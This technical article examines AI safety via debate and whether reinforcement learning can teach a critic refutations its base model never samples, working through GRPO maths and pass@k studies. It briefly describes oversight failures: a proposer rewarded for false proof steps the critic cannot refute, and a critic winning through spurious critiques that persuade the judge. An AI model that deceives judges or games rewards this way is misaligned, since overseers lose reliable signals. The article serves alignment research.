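# Can reinforcement learning teach AI debaters refutations their base model never samples?

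## What is an AI debater trained to do, and what is a refutation it never samples?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers could already train a model on human ratings of its behaviour, but the three were concerned that raters would miss subtle flaws in an answer. They proposed adding an opponent that can win by pointing those flaws out.

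In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Debaters choose their own answers, so either may choose the true one, and both may choose the same one. The arguments are meant to make the reward follow the truth during training, and afterward developers can drop them and use only the opening answer.

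Later experiments often give the two debaters different jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, a proposer solves a mathematics problem and a critic attacks the solution. A smaller model, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether the proposer should win. If the proposer gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Neither reward is based on the correct answer to the problem.

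A small example shows the difficulty the critic faces. Suppose someone asks whether a whole number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when n divides 2ⁿ − 2. The proposer answers yes and offers a four-step proof.

1. Every prime p divides 2ᵖ − 2 (Fermat's little theorem).
2. So every prime passes the test.
3. By a standard converse of the theorem, no other number passes.
4. So the test picks out exactly the primes.

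Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 is false, and 341 is a counterexample. It is not prime, because 341 = 11 × 31, but it passes the test. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 341. So does 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴, and 2³⁴¹ therefore leaves remainder 2. Hence 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2.

A judge who knows no number theory can check this with a pencil. Finding it is another matter. No smaller number breaks step 3, and below a thousand only 561 and 645 join 341, so a critic that tries a dozen small cases will end up with evidence for the false step. A critic that merely complains that step 3 lacks a proof has not refuted it either, because the proposer can call the result standard and invite the judge to try any number up to 340. A refutation, as the word is used here, is a correct argument that a specific claim or step of the opponent is false. The argument from 341 is one.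 (Present-day models have very probably met 341 in their training text. It stands in for an exception that no textbook lists.)

### Why honesty should win, if both sides play perfectly

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In the example, the best reply to step 3 is 341. The proposer loses to a critic that has this reply, so it does better to open with the honest answer, "no, 341 passes too".

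They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems demand. Replace the human judge with a fast program H that reads the question q, the proposer's argument x and the critic's reply y, and outputs 1 if the proposer wins. The proposer can be sure of winning a debate of two moves exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some argument x that wins against every reply y. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge of the same speed who sees only an answer and its justification reaches the smaller class NP (it is smaller as far as anyone knows).

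Counting primes shows how the extra power arises. The proposer states how many primes lie below some enormous number x and how many lie below x/2. If the total is false, the count for at least one half of the range is also false, and the critic names that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and so on, until the dispute concerns a single number that the judge can test. An honest proposer cannot lose, but to beat a dishonest one the critic has to identify the half with the false count, which requires something close to the true counts. The critic has these in the theorem because Irving and colleagues assume that debaters have unlimited computing power.

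The phrase "every reply y" is a problem for trained debaters because it covers all the replies the rules permit, including 341, while a trained critic offers only the replies it happens to generate. If the proposer's argument beats each of those, the proposer gets the reward, even if some other reply would have refuted the argument.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper did not test this gap. Two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to a judge that saw nothing else of the image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. But each move was a choice of one pixel from a short list, and the debaters chose by a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations per move, with full access to the judge. Such a search can try every available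 opening, but there is no comparable list of sentences that might refute a proof.

Irving and colleagues conceded that no practical system can reach optimal play, and they distinguished two questions: whether nearly optimal play is honest, and whether practical training can find it. They also described how training might cycle. Both debaters learn honesty and then lose the skill of exposing lies, and then one of them returns to lying and wins for a while. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that anyone can find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) requires evidence that the debaters have not missed highly rewarded strategies.

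A judge may also fail to recognise a good refutation, which is a separate problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges but gave weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings. In the 341 example, the judge can check the refutation by doing the arithmetic.

### How a language model produces and learns its arguments

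The debaters in current experiments are language models, programs that take a text and compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a response, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and the same prompt can yield different responses. The model viewed as this distribution is called a policy, and one complete response drawn from it during training is called a rollout.

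Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, produces the base model. Developers often train it further before reinforcement learning, for instance on example responses (fine-tuning) or on the responses of a stronger model (distillation). The starting model is the one reinforcement learning begins from, which may or may not be the base model. Kenton and colleagues began from a fine-tuned model. If the 341 argument is missing from the base model and enters with the fine-tuning examples, a critic that later uses it did not learn it from debate.

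In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several responses, called rollouts, to a prompt and scores them. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that higher-scoring responses become more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on submitted code. In debate, it comes from the judge's verdict. In both cases, the usual methods learn only from responses that the current model generated, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

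Debate training is normally self-play, in which copies of one model play both sides. Kenton and colleagues train a single policy on rollouts as proposer and as critic, with a different prompt for each role. Irving and colleagues recommended shared weights because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Shared weights keep the two sides close in strength, but they do not guarantee that the critic finds the refutation, because a network that readily writes step 3 as proposer may for the same reasons seldom question it as critic.

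When the critic misses 341, it receives a low score for whatever it wrote, but the score doesn't indicate what it missed. The false proof gets the same reward as a sound one would. Worse, the critic may still win by attacking step 1, which is correct, in terms that happen to persuade the judge. If such a spurious critique works, training reinforces it.

### Three things that "never samples" can mean

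Suppose developers run the debate about the primality test many times and the critic never produces 341. Let p be the probability that a critic response contains the argument, in any wording. p is almost never zero. Yue and colleagues point out that, with enough attempts, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct line of reasoning. (Sampling settings can make p zero in practice. In their tests, Yue and colleagues used a common setting that excludes unlikely tokens by drawing only from the most probable ones that together hold 95% of the probability at each step.) So "never" has to mean something weaker than "impossible", and it can describe quite different models.

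The critic may have almost no chance of producing the refutation. This could happen if its training text never mentions 341, it makes errors in arithmetic with remainders, and it doesn't tend to search for exceptions. If p is one in a trillion, training will in practice never sample the argument, so reward can't reinforce it. Training would first have to build the missing skills on other material.

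A critic with p at one in a thousand is in a much better position, though a small experiment would not show it. The chance that at least one of N independent rollouts contains the argument is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The chance that at least one rollout contains 341 is about 0.8% with 8 rollouts and about 64% with 1,024. The obstacle here is the sampling budget, the number of rollouts that a training run or a test can use on a given prompt. A larger budget or some luck could produce 341, and if the judge then rewards the critic for it, training can make it common.

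The last possibility is that the critic can search for counterexamples, but this prompt doesn't lead it to. If asked whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, the same critic may well try values in order until it reaches n = 40, where the result is 41 × 41. On the primality test, it reads the words "standard converse" and never starts a search, so p may be as small as for a critic with no relevant skill. Because the critic uses the same weights for every prompt, rewards for patient search on other questions can raise the probability of a search on this one. The critic could then produce refutations it never gave here, without any reward on this prompt. How often skills carry over like this is an empirical question.

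A run of failures does not show which of these models one has. If the argument is absent from 1,024 rollouts, p is probably below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of missing it every time would be only 5%. But p could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Finding out whether the critic searches for exceptions elsewhere requires testing it on other questions.

The distinction became important in 2025, when Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR increased the frequency of correct solutions that the base model could already produce. This effect is called reweighting, and researchers disagree about how much of what reinforcement learning does it explains.

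If debate training only reweights what the base model already samples, the critic will become more reliable with refutations it already gives occasionally. A false step whose refutation it never samples will go unrefuted, and the proposer will be rewarded for it each time. If reinforcement learning can teach the critic new refutations, such false steps may last only until the critic learns to refute them. The question is therefore whether a critic trained on wins and losses before a judge can learn refutations that its base model, for all practical purposes, never samples, and what happens to the proposer's false claims if it cannot.

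## Why does reinforcement learning depend on what the model happens to say?

Suppose the critic has a one-in-a-million chance of answering the false proof about primes with the argument from 341. There is an exact formula for how its weights should change to make it win more often, and the formula includes every response the critic could give, however rare. But there are far too many possible responses to evaluate the formula, so training estimates it from a few rollouts, which will almost certainly not include the argument from 341.

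To keep the calculations simple, suppose the judge makes no mistakes and gives the critic a reward of 1 for a correct refutation and 0 for anything else. The critic's training is then a case of RLVR, so results about RLVR apply to it directly.

### The policy gradient for one prompt

Write π(y) for the probability that the critic gives response y to the prompt, and r(y) for the reward. The critic's average reward is

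J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Only π depends on the weights. The gradient of J, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest, is therefore

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

By the chain rule, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and so

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

This last form is an average over responses, weighted by how often the model gives them, and sampling can estimate such an average. The training program draws N rollouts y₁, …, y_N and computes

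(1/N) Σ r(yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ).

Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that it is close to ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on an example response y also moves the weights along ∇log π(y), but in reinforcement learning the model being trained writes the examples, so a response that appears in no rollout has no term in the sum.

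The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. But with eight rollouts per group and a refutation of probability 0.000001, the estimate is exactly zero in all but about eight groups in a million. In those eight, it is 125,000 times the true gradient. The average approaches the true gradient only over many millions of groups, and a training run will sample this prompt in far fewer, so unbiasedness is little help to the critic.

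The formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives these chances of at least one success in n rollouts.

| Probability per rollout | 8 rollouts | 80 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 0.1% |

Real training runs mostly fall in the first two columns. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a 2025 report on training models for mathematics and code, describes runs with 8 or 16 rollouts per question. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for ten steps on the same 1,024 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt at each step, or 80 per prompt in total. In such a run, about 77 of a thousand prompts in the first row of the table would yield a success, and which ones would be a matter of chance.

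Developers can also spread the rollouts unevenly. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) observes that equal budgets give easy questions more rollouts than they need while hard ones yield nothing. Moving rollouts to the hard questions helps in the first row and does almost nothing in the second. A million rollouts on one prompt would give a 63% chance of at least one refutation. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that experiments with debate, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and put the cost of generating 52,500 debate responses for one question at about $500. At that price, a million critiques for one prompt would cost around $9,500.

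### GRPO compares rollouts with each other

Most implementations subtract a baseline b from each reward before computing the update, and the difference is called the advantage. The average update stays the same because Σ π(y) always equals 1, so its gradient, Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), is zero. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise and makes responses with below-average rewards less probable.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the rollouts themselves. The program samples a group of G responses to one prompt and gives each the advantage

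Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

In a group of eight responses with one success, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, about 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success (7/8)/(√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65, and each failure −1/√7, about −0.38. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8 under the root. The success then gets 2.47.) With four successes in eight, each would get only 1. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, in general, a correct response gets the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct responses.

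So GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success, which is useful when the success is a real discovery. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes the weight on such a rollout as disproportionate. There is reason for caution because standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the false starts in the rollout that reached 341 get the same 2.65 as the arithmetic that refuted step 3. If a rollout reached a right answer through a faulty argument, GRPO would reinforce the fault just as strongly.

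If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these "silent groups" and calculates how often eight rollouts avoid them. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 0.992 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.337 when it succeeds one time in twenty. For a small success rate p and a group of G rollouts, the chance is roughly Gp.

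Whether the weights stay unchanged when all sampled responses earn the same reward depends on details of the set-up. *DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a trained reward model, whose graded scores will rarely be exactly equal. Its objective also penalized drift from a reference model, and that penalty changes the weights even when all the rewards are equal. But the penalty only pulls the policy back toward the reference, so it gives no information about which response would have won.

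A different baseline would let the program learn from a group of failures by making them less probable. This would help only a little, because nearly everything the critic could write besides those eight failures is also wrong. Suppose each response had its own adjustable probability, and training removed failures that together held half of all the probability. Every other response would become twice as probable, so the refutation would go from one in a million to two in a million.

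### Rare responses grow slowly even with exact gradients

More rollouts would remove the noise from the estimate. They would not remove the slow start, which a model with a single parameter shows clearly. Let z be the parameter and let the probability of the refutation be p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. Its derivative is p(1 − p). The average reward is simply p, so exact gradient ascent changes z at the rate p(1 − p), and by the chain rule

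dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) is there because a rare response contributes little to the average reward. The other is there because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. Integrating from a starting value p₀ up to one half gives a time of

(1 − p₀)/p₀ − p₀/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀),

where one unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1. For small p₀ the first term dominates and the time is about 1/p₀. From one in a thousand it takes about 1,013 units, and from one in a million it takes about a million. Half of that million goes on the first doubling, from one in a million to two.

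A different objective can shorten the climb. Davis and Recht show that common algorithms follow the gradient of an increasing function of p instead of p itself. The function is close to the arcsine of √p for GRPO with large groups, and to log p for rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on its correct responses. Both functions are steeper than p near zero. In the one-parameter model, the climb from one in a million takes about 2,000 units with 2 arcsin √p and about 15 with log p.

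These gains require proportionally more rollouts. To follow log p exactly, the program has to sample until it finds a correct response, which takes a million rollouts on average before the first update. GRPO behaves like the arcsine only if the group is large enough to contain several successes. For groups of eight and a tiny p, Davis and Recht's formula reduces to the ordinary gradient multiplied by √7, so a million units become about 380,000. The rescaling makes better use of a correct response only after the model has sampled one.

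Learning slows further if other responses win nearly as often. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains that when every response has its own parameter, exact gradient ascent changes each parameter at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. In the paper's example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Gradient ascent needs more than 7,000 iterations to get away from the second-best action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the same example, along with a version in which the starting probabilities of the best and second-best actions are swapped. In that version, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations.

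In the unlucky case, the probability of the second-best action grows first because that action is more common. Once it dominates, the average reward is near 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only 0.1, which the gradient multiplies by that action's very small probability. A critic could get stuck in the same way. If the complaint that step 3 lacks a proof already wins nine debates in ten, the argument from 341 can add at most one more win in ten, and training will hardly reinforce it until it is common.

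### The best policy under a penalty for change

Many training objectives include the penalty mentioned above, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the starting model. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's responses of log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the starting model. The objective is then

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

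and β sets the price of moving away. One can solve this exactly. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

r(y) − β (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is the same constant for every response. Rearranging shows that the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) develops a Bayesian reading, in which the starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood.

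This optimum only reweights the starting model's responses. A response with probability zero stays at zero, and two refutations with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model. The change in probability can still be very large. Suppose a refutation has π₀ = 0.000001 and reward 1, every other response has reward 0, and β = 0.05. The refutation's odds are then multiplied by exp(1/0.05) = exp(20), about 485 million. This raises them from about one in a million to 485 to 1 in its favour, so its probability at the optimum is 0.998.

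The result is sensitive to β. At β = 0.1, the same refutation ends with a probability of only 2.2%. It reaches one half when β is 1/ln(1,000,000), about 0.072. With β = 0.05, a refutation with a starting probability of one in a trillion would end at 0.05%, so the penalty creates a cutoff below which refutations stay rare. (*DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient to 0.04, but it applied the penalty token by token and normalised its rewards, so the numbers are not directly comparable.) If β is zero, as it is in many recent runs, there is no cutoff, and the best policy gives only correct refutations, however rare they were at the start.

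So the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights responses does not tell us which refutations a critic can learn. An ideal reweighting would take the critic from almost never giving the argument from 341 to almost always giving it. Training can't do this in practice because it must sample a response before it can raise that response's probability.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this into a lower bound on the number of samples needed. They define a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the starting model. In the example, it is 0.998 divided by 0.000001, or about a million. They prove that, to guarantee a near-optimal result, an algorithm that learns about a policy by sampling from it needs at least as many samples, up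 to constants, as the smaller of this coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward. Here the smaller is the million. The theorem covers a simplified kind of policy, roughly a language model in which only the last layer can change. Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of rewards an algorithm needs to see, but within this framework it cannot reduce the number of samples below the bound.

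Their results include one way around this limit, under further assumptions. If the algorithm can return to a partly written response and explore from there, a bound on single tokens replaces the bound on whole responses. This matters for long arguments such as proofs, which may be very improbable as a whole even though each step is fairly probable given the steps before it.

Best-of-N selection is a simpler form of reweighting that requires no training. A judge picks the best of n sampled responses. Because a response must be sampled to be chosen, selection can multiply its probability by at most n. Ten samples can raise a refutation's probability from one in a million to at most one in a hundred thousand, whereas the KL optimum multiplied it by nearly a million.

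Arcadia Alignment uses best-of-N as a cheap stand-in for debate training. For each question, the group samples 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scores every pair. If we rank the critiques of one solution from 1 (weakest) to 50 (strongest), the critique of rank k wins a best-of-n selection with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The strongest critique's probability rises from 2% to about 18% at n = 10 and approaches 100% as n grows, but a refutation missing from the pool of 50 stays at zero. A refutation with p = 0.001 has only a 5% chance of being in the pool. Arcadia Alignment also notes that the method changes no weights, so it cannot show whether success on one question helps with another, which matters when comparing it with training.

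### Why shared weights change the calculation

All the one-prompt calculations treat a response as if it had its own dial, which nothing but its own rewards could turn up. With dials of this kind, the outlook for unsampled responses is poor. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out what happens when a group contains some successes but misses a rare correct response. If μ is the probability of any correct response and τ that of the rare one, the chance of such a group is

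(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

for N rollouts. Suppose that valid but ordinary refutations win half the time, so that μ = 0.5, and that a deeper one has τ = 0.001. With eight rollouts, 98% of the groups lead to an update and miss the deeper refutation. The sampled responses gain probability, and since probabilities add up to 1, some of the gain can come from the deeper one. Plyusov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the correct responses can rise while that of the unsampled correct ones falls. In their simulation with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct, groups of intermediate size concentrated the probability on a few correct actions. Very small groups caused less concentration because they seldom led to any update, and very large ones because they missed so little.

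A neural network has no separate dials. Its weights are shared, so an update after one rollout changes the probabilities of countless other responses. For a small step with learning rate η on a sampled response y with advantage A, the log-probability of any other response y′, to the same prompt or a different one, changes by approximately

η × A × (∇log π(y) · ∇log π(y′)),

where the dot stands for the inner product of the two gradients. If the changes to the weights that raise y also raise y′, the product is positive, and rewarding y makes y′ more probable too, although no rollout ever contained it. If the two call for opposite changes, rewarding y makes y′ rarer.

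Training on other prompts could make a refutation much more likely to be sampled, as an invented example shows. Suppose that to refute step 3 the critic must start looking for a counterexample (a chance of 1 in 100), carry on as far as 341 (1 in 1,000) and get the remainders right (1 in 10). The chance of doing all three is one in a million. If training on other prompts, where counterexamples are easier to find, raises the three chances to 1 in 2, 1 in 5 and 4 in 5, the refutation has a probability of 0.08, and a group of eight rollouts contains it almost half the time. GRPO can then reinforce the argument directly.

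Davis and Recht warn that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, fine-tuning cannot make progress, however the algorithm is refined. This is clearly true for a single prompt with its own parameters. Across a whole training set, progress requires the model to succeed on some prompts, but these need not include the one with the false step 3. How far success on those prompts spreads to this one depends on the inner products, which no general theorem determines. The policies in Foster and colleagues' lower bound already share parameters across responses and prompts, so sharing alone does not rule out the worst case.

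Reinforcement learning can also make correct answers harder to sample. A critic rewarded for short, confident objections on easy prompts may become less likely to begin a long search on a hard one. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes that each had exactly one correct route, and found that the share of mazes solved within many attempts could fall. Rewards on a maze could only strengthen its one solution, so the decline presumably came from updates on other mazes.

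Mei and Osband encountered the same difficulty in theory. They propose a modified gradient that gives little weight to rare, bad actions, and they prove that it escapes a poor start quickly when each situation has its own parameters. In a case they construct, two situations share parameters and pull them in opposite directions, and the method can settle on a suboptimal policy. But on a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, it recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

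Several papers on language models assume that a model comes to solve hard prompts only through what it learns from other prompts. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) states that under standard GRPO, a model can improve on prompts with no successes only indirectly, by learning from nearby prompts of intermediate difficulty. This indirect progress seems to stall, since in *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) the number of problems per batch with no successes soon stopped falling under ordinary GRPO.

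Zhu and colleagues counted how many training prompts switched from unsolved to solved, and from solved to unsolved, after further training. They labelled a prompt solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was correct. In one replay of the training, an average of 120 prompts became solved and 116 became unsolved. In a second replay, the figures were 118 and 103. Sampling luck probably accounts for many of these switches. A prompt with a constant success rate of 1 in 64 will be labelled solved in 63% of sets of 64 rollouts, so its label will often change even if the model has learned nothing. There may also be real gains on some prompts and real losses on others, but these counts are not enough to distinguish either from chance.

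## What did the 2025 pass@k studies find, and do they show what they claim?

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of a model's k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@1,000 is closer to what the model could solve if someone else picked out the right answer. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues used large values of k to argue that the reasoning abilities of RLVR models "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

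### How to estimate pass@k

The direct method is to sample k responses to each problem and check whether any is correct. This is noisy, because each problem contributes a single yes or no. Yue and colleagues instead take n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the correct ones as c, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. Each group is a fair sample of k responses, so the estimate is right on average.

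Suppose a model tries a problem four times and succeeds once. Three of the six possible pairs of responses include the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Calculating it from the observed accuracy of 1/4, as 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44, gives estimates that are too low on average. For k = 4 the estimate is 1, since the only group of four contains the success. The last point of a pass@k curve, where k equals the number of responses sampled (n), therefore involves no averaging over groups of responses, and one lucky response is enough to count a problem as solved. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024.

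The pass@k curves of a model before and after training can cross when training helps on some problems and hurts on others. For example, a model might solve each of ten problems in 5% of attempts before training. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and the other four once in 10,000 attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solves about 99% of the problems and the trained model about 60%.

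### Base models catch up as k grows

Yue and colleagues found crossings like this in mathematics, code generation and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained these with GRPO on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Yue and colleagues added two models with strong competition results, Oat-Zero (7 billion parameters) and DAPO (32 billion), the latter named after a variant of GRPO. The tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The base and RL-trained models received the same prompts, without worked examples. Responses could run to 16,384 tokens, and the sampling temperature was 0.6, which makes the most likely tokens even likelier.

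The trained models did better with one attempt, and Oat-Zero and DAPO led by nearly 30 points on AIME24. The base models caught up and then passed them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions that includes many on physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same for code and visual reasoning, although those comparisons are with the fine-tuned or distilled models that the runs started from. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rates on individual Minerva problems resemble the ten-problem example. Training raised the rates on many problems to nearly 100% and left fewer at 10% or 20%, but it also increased the number of problems with no successes.

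Yue and colleagues ran GRPO themselves on Qwen2.5-7B to follow the change during training. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and held out 821 problems for testing. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
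|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only about three points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by more than four. Much of the later training seems to have overfitted the model to the training problems.

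Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently overtake trained ones at large k, but their detailed figures are less uniform. They compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and all six matched or beat the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems. Reinforce++ beat the base model at k = 256 by about half a point on each of the training problems, the held-out problems and MATH500. Differences of this size may be noise, though the smallest losses to the base model, at 0.8 of a point, are only slightly bigger.

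The clearer result is that all six algorithms left first-attempt accuracy far below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues subtract the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 and call the difference the sampling efficiency gap. It was between 41 and 45 points for every algorithm on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, and between 21 and 23 on MATH500, where the trained models already solved about three problems in four at the first attempt. To close the gap, a model would have to solve at the first attempt even the problems that the base model solves only once in 256 attempts. For such a problem, a group of eight rollouts has only a 3% chance of containing a correct answer, so most training steps on it teach the model nothing about how to solve it.

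Yue and colleagues tried three changes, and none let the trained model keep its lead over the base model at large k. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. That run stopped at 220 steps for lack of computing power, before the model had converged, so it is weak evidence about what larger budgets would do. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's helped a little.

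### Are the trained model's arguments already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues go beyond the claim about which problems a model can solve and conclude that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model. They offer two kinds of evidence.

The trained models mostly solved problems that their base models could already solve. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On about fifty consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, of which 19 were the same and one was new. This fits the idea that training made known successes more frequent. But two models can solve the same problem by different arguments, so the overlap is only indirect evidence about their reasoning.

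The other kind of evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a response of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 1.2 means the model gave tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1/1.2, or 83%. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of its range on its own responses. So, token by token, the trained model was writing the kind of text the base model already gave high probability.

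Two problems are a very small sample. Even with two thousand, average perplexity would not give the probability of a whole response, which is its perplexity raised to the power −T, where T is its length in tokens. At a perplexity of 1.2, a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. The base model will almost certainly never write that exact text, but the same is true of nearly any long text, including text it has already written. Perplexity does not measure the useful quantity, which is the probability that the model gives the argument in some wording.

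The average can also hide the one step that matters. Suppose 999 tokens of a critique are routine for the base model, and one token, where the critic starts testing 341, has a probability of one in a million. That token raises the critique's perplexity only from 1.20 to about 1.22. A refutation that training would almost never sample can therefore have nearly the same perplexity as a routine one.

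### Where the lost problems go

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models question by question, using many more samples per question. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 responses to each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 to each question in science, factual knowledge, logic and code. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did. All the starting models had already been fine-tuned or distilled. The two ProRL models in the table were trained for unusually long.

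| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
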